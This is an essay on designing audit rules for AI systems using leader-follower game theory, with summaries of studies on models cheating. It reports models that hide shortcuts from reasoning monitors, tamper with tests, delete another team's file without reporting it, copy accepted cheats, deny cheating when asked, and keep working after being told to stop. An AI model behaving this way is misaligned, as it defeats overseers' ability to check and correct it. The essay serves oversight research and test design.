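Sampling error can also help a leader. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's zero-sum examples, the leader plays its first action with probability p, and the follower's three possible responses give the leader expected payoffs of p, 1 − p and 3 − 4p. The best commitment is p = 1/2, which guarantees the leader an expected payoff of 0.5. Suppose the follower sees only one draw. If it sees the first action, it concludes that p = 1 and picks the third response, expecting the leader to get −1, but the leader gets 1. If it sees the other action, it concludes that p = 0 and picks the first response, which gives the leader 0.5. The two draws are equally likely, so the leader averages 0.75, which is 50% more than the guarantee.

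In a zero-sum game, the follower's mistakes never hurt the leader, and this includes misreading the rule. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) prove in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* that a defender in a zero-sum security game can therefore plan as if the attacker knew the schedule exactly, and lose little by it. Compared with the best schedule against an attacker who sees k patrols, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. They also give a game that isn't zero-sum in which the same approach does nearly 0.5 worse than the best schedule, on a scale from −1 to 1, even when k is large.

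Muthukumar and Sahai prove that in other games, the most a leader can gain over the standard payoff from the follower's confusion shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the sample size. To gain, the leader has to provoke a mistake that helps it. Such mistakes become exponentially rare as the sample grows if the leader commits to a rule well inside a region. Near a border, mistakes remain common but can raise the leader's payoff only slightly. Both sides therefore usually do better if the follower learns the rule accurately, even though their interests conflict.

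In the audit game, the overseer gains nothing by concealing the audit rate if the AI's estimate of it is right on average. If the true rate is p, the estimate reaches 0.25 with probability at most p/0.25 = 4p, so at rates below 0.25 the overseer gets at most 4p(10 − 4p), which is less than 9. At rates of 0.25 or more, it gets at most 10 − 4p, which is at most 9. The overseer could do better only if the AI systematically overestimated the rate.

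### How an AI system might learn the rule

An AI system can learn about an audit rate from its training episodes, from a written policy or from the context of a particular job.

Training gives the AI a sample of the overseer's audit decisions, probably a smaller one than the number of episodes suggests. Complying earns the AI 0 with or without an audit, so its reward reveals something about the audit rate only when it tries a shortcut. If it tried 20 shortcuts in 1,000 episodes, its reward reflects 20 audit decisions. The overseer can enlarge the sample by reporting every audit after the job, including those that found nothing.

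Training also corrects the AI's underestimates of the rate more reliably than its overestimates. If the AI underestimates the rate, it keeps taking shortcuts and getting caught, so further training tends to raise its estimate. If it overestimates the rate, it stops taking shortcuts and gets no more evidence. Long training therefore favours the overseer somewhat, but any error left when training ends may persist.

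The AI may also underestimate the audit rate because it includes experience from before the rule took effect. Suppose it took 20 shortcuts in early training, when there were no audits, and then 20 more under the rate the overseer plans to use. If it counts all 40 equally, it needs at least ten detections among the last 20 before it complies. A rate of 0.45, which was nearly optimal when the AI had seen only 20 shortcuts, all under the planned rate, now gives the overseer a payoff of only about 3.4. The best rate is now about 0.7, with a payoff of 7.1. The overseer would do better to use its planned rate from the start of training.

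A written policy gives the AI the rate without sampling error, but the AI must recognize that the policy is current and applies to its work. Putting a notice in the instructions for a job avoids most of that confusion, although the AI may weigh the notice against what it learned in training. If it gives equal weight to a stated rate of 0.30 and a remembered rate of 0.10, it acts as if the rate were 0.20 and takes the shortcut. To prevent this, the overseer would have to state and use a rate of 0.40, for a payoff of 8.4.

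### Seeing a rule and believing it

Huck and Müller credit Thomas Schelling's 1960 work with the point that, for a commitment to be useful, the leader must be unable to reverse it and must communicate it reliably. An overseer that fails on either condition sees the AI take shortcuts at an audit rate that should deter them, but the remedies differ. Giving the AI more observations or a clearer notice helps if it misreads the rate, but not if it reads the rate correctly and expects the overseer to stop auditing.

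Suppose the AI believes with probability b that the overseer will keep the announced rate, and otherwise expects no audits. It complies only if b times the rate is at least 0.25. The overseer therefore has to audit at a rate of 0.25/b and gets 10 − 1/b.

| AI's trust in the announcement | Audit rate needed | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 8.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 8 |
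| 25% | 1.00 | 6 |
| Below 25% | none is enough | 0 |

The overseer saves 4p per job by secretly stopping its audits, so it gains more from breaking its promise when the promised audit rate is higher. Raising the rate to reduce an AI's distrust may therefore increase it if the AI understands this incentive.

The overseer's promise is more credible if the AI can see past audits. At a rate of 0.30, the chance of 20 jobs in a row without an audit is less than one in a thousand, so an AI that sees such a run can be fairly sure that the audits have stopped. By then, the overseer has saved 20 × 1.2 = 24. If the AI takes the shortcut on every later job, the overseer loses 8.8 on each and is worse off overall after three. The overseer therefore has a reason to keep the promise except near the end of the work. An AI that can't tell which jobs the overseer audited wouldn't notice that the audits had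 stopped, so poor visibility can lead the AI to distrust the promise as well as misread the rule.

Muthukumar and Sahai leave this problem open. Their follower takes the commitment for granted, and they note that in a real relationship the follower would have to come to believe in it over time. In the early rounds, a sensible follower might allow for the possibility that the leader isn't committed at all. An overseer of a newly trained AI system is in those early rounds, unless the system has learned from how the overseer treated its predecessors.

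The overseer can also remove the temptation to audit less by using software that it can't quietly switch off, and the software doesn't have to fix the exact rate. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can commit only to a set of actions and remain free to choose within it. If the sets are separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs with full commitment and with none. An overseer that can guarantee only a rate between 0.20 and 0.40 gets a payoff of 0, because the AI expects it to choose 0.20. With a guaranteed minimum of 0.30, it gets 8.8, because it has no reason to audit more than that and the AI knows it can't audit less.

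### Deliberately ambiguous rules

A leader might be deliberately vague, for example by announcing only that the audit rate is between 0 and 0.5. In *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games*, Collina, Derr and Roth (2024) analyse commitments to a set of rules. Their followers are ambiguity-averse, meaning that they judge each response by its worst result over the set. An ambiguity-averse AI would plan for a rate of 0.5 and comply. But Collina and colleagues also judge the leader by her worst case, so the overseer's payoff counts as 8, less than the 9 from a clear rule. They prove that ambiguity never helps the leader against a single follower that can randomize.

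With two or more followers, an ambiguous rule can help the leader without limit. For example, an airport authority faces several kinds of threat and can check for each. With a clear rule, it has to check for every threat reasonably often to deter everyone. With an ambiguous rule, each attacker fears that the day's check will be for his own kind of threat, so one check a day can deter them all.

Suppose an overseer runs two AI systems that take different shortcuts, and each audit detects only one kind. Under a clear rule, the overseer must audit for each kind at a rate of 0.25, at a total cost of 2 per pair of jobs. The overseer could instead announce that it will audit for one of the two kinds at that rate, without saying which. Two ambiguity-averse systems would both comply, and the cost would fall to 1.

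Collina and colleagues base their assumption of ambiguity aversion on studies of people, and an AI system may not share that aversion. A system that thought the two kinds of audit equally likely would expect a rate of 0.125 for its own shortcut and would take the shortcut. A system that could observe earlier audits would soon learn which kind the overseer was using.

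## Testing the rule on real AI systems

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts changed what a model wrote about its work more than it changed the work. The penalty had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

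The model wrote about shortcuts less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that usually go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause.

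An overseer counting those words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If the 26% figure is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not disclose rose from 11 to 46. This was one small run that was not used in any production model, so the exact percentages may not recur.

Suppose the overseer in the audit game audits by reading the AI's reasoning, and so catches only the shortcuts that the AI mentions. At the start of Google's run, the AI would mention 88.8% of them. At an audit rate of p, a shortcut would be worth 1 − 4 × 0.888p to the AI, so a rate of 0.30 would deter it. At the end of the run, the AI would mention only 63.6%, and a rate of 0.30 would no longer be enough, because deterrence would require a rate of about 0.39. No audit rate would deter an AI that could always leave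 its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

OpenAI had encountered the same problem earlier. *CoT Monitoring* reports that light training pressure on the reasoning produced more capable and better aligned agents. Vaid (2026) recounts in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that under strong pressure, agents kept taking shortcuts and wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may not prevent this. Vaid cites a 2026 study in which models penalized only for their final actions still learned to conceal shortcuts, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

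### The same tests on twenty models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

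The table gives results for six of the models. Some of the results come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows what an overseer in the audit game would get at a rate of 0.30 if the model took the shortcut as often in the game as it did in these results.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Overseer's payoff |
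|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | 3.3 |

Three of these models come from one developer, and their rates differ by a factor of almost eight. So an overseer can't assume that a rule that works for one model will work for another from the same developer.

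An average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If an overseer mostly gave it work like that one scenario, the relevant figure would be 20%.

### What happens when the rule changes

A model's cheating rate under one set of conditions doesn't show how it would respond to a different rule. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. In the second, they told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately and named some things not to do. In the third, they listed prohibited actions in more detail, told the models that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

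The models tried to cheat on 33.0% of puzzles under the first instructions, 18.6% under the second and 8.5% under the third. On average, they responded in the direction the theory predicts. Overall, they also solved more puzzles without cheating, with 132 under the first instructions and 174 under the third.

Individual models were much less predictable. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 puzzles under the first instructions, 2 under the second and none under the third. Gemini 3 Flash went from 7 to 16 and then to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cheat on three puzzles every time. Kouremetis (2026), in a blog summary of *Every Model Cheats*, counts four models that cheated more when instructed not to. Each model tried each puzzle only once per set of instructions, so a change of one or two puzzles means little, but Gemini 3 Flash's increase from 7 to 16 is probably not due to chance alone.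 An overseer who relied on the average would have given that model the milder warning and more than doubled its cheating attempts.

The experiment can't show why cheating fell. The third set of instructions explained in more detail what counted as cheating and also threatened a penalty, so the clearer explanation, rather than the threat, may have reduced cheating. The first set did not forbid searching the web for solutions. The cheating that remained involved less searching for published answers and more probing of the test system itself.

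*Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, comes closer to isolating the effect of an audit. In one experiment, the model had to make a chart program draw within 150 milliseconds without changing the picture it produced. The model learned that the automatic check for both requirements was temporarily off. In 2 of 77 runs, it met the time limit by spoiling the picture, noted that nothing would catch this, and marked the work as ready.

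The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before the decision. The cheating disappeared when they told the model that the check was back on, but changed little when they told it that the check was still off, so a mere reminder of the check doesn't explain the result. The audit game predicts this response, though the evidence comes from one model and one run, which they chose because the model had cheated in it.

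In another task, the model had to add an automatic check for type errors to a program that already contained 258 of them. It avoided fixing them all in 69 of 100 runs. Announcing a review by a senior engineer reduced this avoidance more than announcing one by a simple pattern-matching script. With the script, the model often switched to a workaround it predicted the script would miss. The model was responding to its chance of getting caught, which depends on the quality of audits as well as their frequency.

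The third experiment used a programming problem with one faulty test out of six, so an honest solution couldn't pass them all. DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated much more often when failing one test meant a reward of zero than when it received a reward for each test passed. Once there was some partial credit, its size made no difference to how often the model cheated, whereas a follower that maximizes expected reward should cheat less as the reward for honest work increases. If other models share this pattern, an overseer might reduce cheating more by giving a little credit for an honest failure than by carefully adjusting the penalty for cheating.

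### What other agents are doing

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming tasks that contained a faulty test. The instructions always forbade cheating and let an agent stop and report the problem instead. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of these agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

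Telling agents how the system judged their work could also be enough to make them cheat. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams that had an empty record and weren't told this. The two groups also differed in whether agents worked alone or in teams, but lone agents who weren't told this rarely cheated either.

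In the audit game, suppose 16 AIs share a record, each takes the shortcut on 4% of jobs, and the overseer audits 30% of jobs. Tested alone, the AIs would earn the overseer about 8.4 per job. When they work as a team, there is a 37% chance that the overseer misses at least one shortcut in the first round and it enters the record as accepted work. If 94% of the AIs then copied it, the overseer would get about 0.5 per job in the next round. The average payoff in that round, across teams with and without an accepted shortcut, would be about 5.6 per job, and lower if the AIs also copied shortcuts that the overseer had caught.

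In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% after a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so agents could learn a working method from the record even when it also showed that the method was forbidden.

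This complicates the advice to let the AI see past audits. An overseer can publish how many jobs it audited and how many shortcuts it found without revealing the shortcuts. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops the spread.

Warnings from honest teammates helped most before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How far cheating spreads may therefore depend heavily on the problem. Every problem in the study had the same kind of fault.

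### When training changes what the AI wants

The standard model treats the follower's utilities as fixed, so changing the leader's rule x changes only the follower's action. If the leader trains the follower under the rule, the utilities can change as well. The follower then maximizes u_f(x, a; θ(x)) instead of u_f(x, a), where θ(x) stands for the aims produced by training under x. An overseer who estimates the AI's utilities before training may therefore choose a rule based on utilities the AI no longer has after training.

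Vaid cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models that had learned to game one kind of task also gamed unrelated ones. According to a news report by InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) claims that common remedies can leave such misalignment in place but hide it until something in the context triggers it.

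Some behaviour in *why do models task game* is also hard to explain with the payoffs an overseer would write down. The researchers told DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash that nobody would keep their work and that they didn't need to do anything more. Both often kept trying to reach the time limit, and Gemini did so even when asked to end the session immediately. Training that rewards finished tasks could have produced a lasting drive to finish them, although the experiment doesn't test what caused the behaviour.

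A model's own statements about what it wants are weaker evidence. Just before cheating, DeepSeek v4 Pro often wrote that it wanted to pass. When the researchers made it write something else instead, cheating fell by only about five percentage points, and the true effect could be zero.

Behaviour can also carry over between jobs without any change in aims. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents who had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Most of the difference disappeared without the original conversation, whereas a change that training makes to the model itself would persist in a new one.

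To see what changing aims would do in the audit game, suppose the AI's gain from an undetected shortcut depends on how many shortcuts it got away with in training. If the overseer audits training jobs at rate t, the gain is 1 + 2(1 − t), which is 1 when every training job is audited and 3 when none are. The formula is made up, but it seems plausible that less auditing in training would make the gain larger.

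An overseer that planned for a gain of 1 and audited a quarter of training jobs would raise the gain to 2.5. It would then need an audit rate of about 0.45 to deter the AI in deployment, so it would earn 0 at the planned rate of 0.25. If it used the same rate in training and deployment, it would need about 0.42. If it audited every training job, 0.25 would be enough in deployment.

Heavier auditing in training could also teach the AI concealment, as in Google's run. If it kept the AI's gain at 1 but left audits able to catch only 63.6% of shortcuts, the deployment threshold would be 0.39 and most of the benefit would be lost. Whether to audit training more heavily therefore depends on which effect is stronger, and only an experiment on the system in question could show which is stronger.

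The Stackelberg model is still useful after training, because a deployed AI with fixed weights has the aims its training gave it and can still respond to announced rules. DeepSeek v4 Pro did so when it learned that the check was back on. The overseer can estimate those aims and leave a margin for error, but the estimate applies only to that version of the AI.

During training, the overseer still moves first and wants the rule that leads to the best behaviour. It can no longer work out the AI's response from a payoff table, so it has to measure which behaviour each rule produces. A margin δ in units of the AI's utility means little if that utility is changing. It is safer to measure how far the rule can change before the behaviour changes.

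### A test procedure

Suppose the overseer plans to audit 30% of jobs and believes the AI is quantal with λ = 20, so that it rarely chooses worse actions. Before deployment, the overseer writes down its prediction that the AI will take a shortcut on 1.8% of jobs, or about 7 in a trial of 400, with a 95% range of 3 to 13. Vaid likewise fixed the sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a range for each prediction before starting each experiment. A written prediction stops the overseer from deciding afterwards that 25 shortcuts were roughly what it expected. But it can't reveal a problem in anything the overseer didn't predict or measure.

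The overseer then raises and lowers the rate slightly, telling the AI which rate applies to each batch. It should change nothing else, or it couldn't distinguish the effect of a penalty from the effect of a clearer explanation. To count shortcuts without changing the stated rate, it can examine the remaining jobs later without penalizing what it finds. The table shows the expected number of shortcuts in 400 jobs at each rate for several kinds of AI.

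| AI | Rate of 0.27 | Rate of 0.30 | Rate of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal with λ = 20, as predicted | 67 | 7 | 1 |
| Takes the shortcut on 1.8% of jobs at any rate | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Never errs, gains 1.2 from a shortcut | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Tempted AI, gains 3 from a shortcut | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Ordinary AI that never errs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tempted AI that recognizes the trial and complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

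Testing only an audit rate of 0.30 can't distinguish an AI that responds as predicted from one that ignores the rate. Testing 0.27 as well separates them and shows how close the planned rate is to a sudden change. If the prediction is right, the overseer would lose about 600 to shortcuts in the 0.27 batch, so that batch should use low-stakes jobs. A higher rate is also worth testing, because a stricter rule can increase cheating, as it did with Gemini 3 Flash. The last two rows show that no small change in the rate can separate an honest AI from one that behaves well only in trials.

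The overseer should measure an outcome that the rule doesn't reward. In Google's run, the words in the reasoning became a poor measure once the penalty applied to them, while the solutions still showed what the model was doing. Hidden tests and later failures in use can also serve as measures, as long as nobody feeds them back into training. Asking the AI isn't enough, since Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

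An automatic detector can flag honest submissions and miss cheating, so Vaid had language models read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others, without knowing which experimental condition each came from. In the first experiment, these readers judged only 78% of the flagged submissions to be cheating, and Vaid revised the detector. The readers could have shared blind spots with the agents they judged.

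A random tenth is also a small sample for finding rare problems. If the overseer's detector flags 7 of 400 jobs and a check of 39 others finds nothing, the 95% upper confidence bound on undetected shortcuts is still nearly 30. The check also can't find a shortcut that leaves no trace in what the reader sees.

Each new model needs a new trial. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated only six days apart, but Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. The trial should also use the same tools and shared records as deployment, since Vaid's agents behaved very differently alone and in teams. Repeating the trial can detect changes between versions, but not changes that occur after the trial, such as when an accepted shortcut enters a shared record.

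Finally, the overseer decides in advance which result would make it withdraw the rule. It might set the limit at 13 shortcuts in 400 jobs at the planned rate. If the prediction is right, the chance of exceeding that limit by luck is less than 2%. The trial would exceed it about 93% of the time if the true share of shortcuts is 5%, but only about a third of the time if it is 3%. Failing to detect a 3% share matters little if a shortcut earns the overseer nothing, because the payoff falls only from 8.6 to 8.5. If each shortcut instead had a payoff of −50, the same failure would lower the overseer's payoff by about 0.7, and it would want a longer trial with a lower limit.

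The overseer needs a second condition based on the pattern across rates. For example, it could withdraw the rule if the AI took clearly more shortcuts at a rate of 0.33 than at 0.27, because the overseer's model of the AI would then be wrong even if the total stayed below the limit. After a failure, the overseer needs a new prediction and fresh jobs because of the optimizer's curse.

This testing weakens the commitment because the AI may doubt that the announced audit rate still applies. If the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the overseer has cut the rate, the overseer must announce a rate of 0.278 to deter it when the cut could end audits, but only 0.256 when the rate cannot fall below 0.20. The overseer can therefore keep most of the benefit of commitment by fixing in advance the lowest rate it may use and the results that would trigger a change.

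An overseer that uses trials to raise the audit rate, but never to lower it, can avoid rewarding an AI that complies only until the trial ends. However, it would keep running audits that a well-behaved AI doesn't need, and an AI that benefits from a low rate would still have a reason to hide its shortcuts during the trial.
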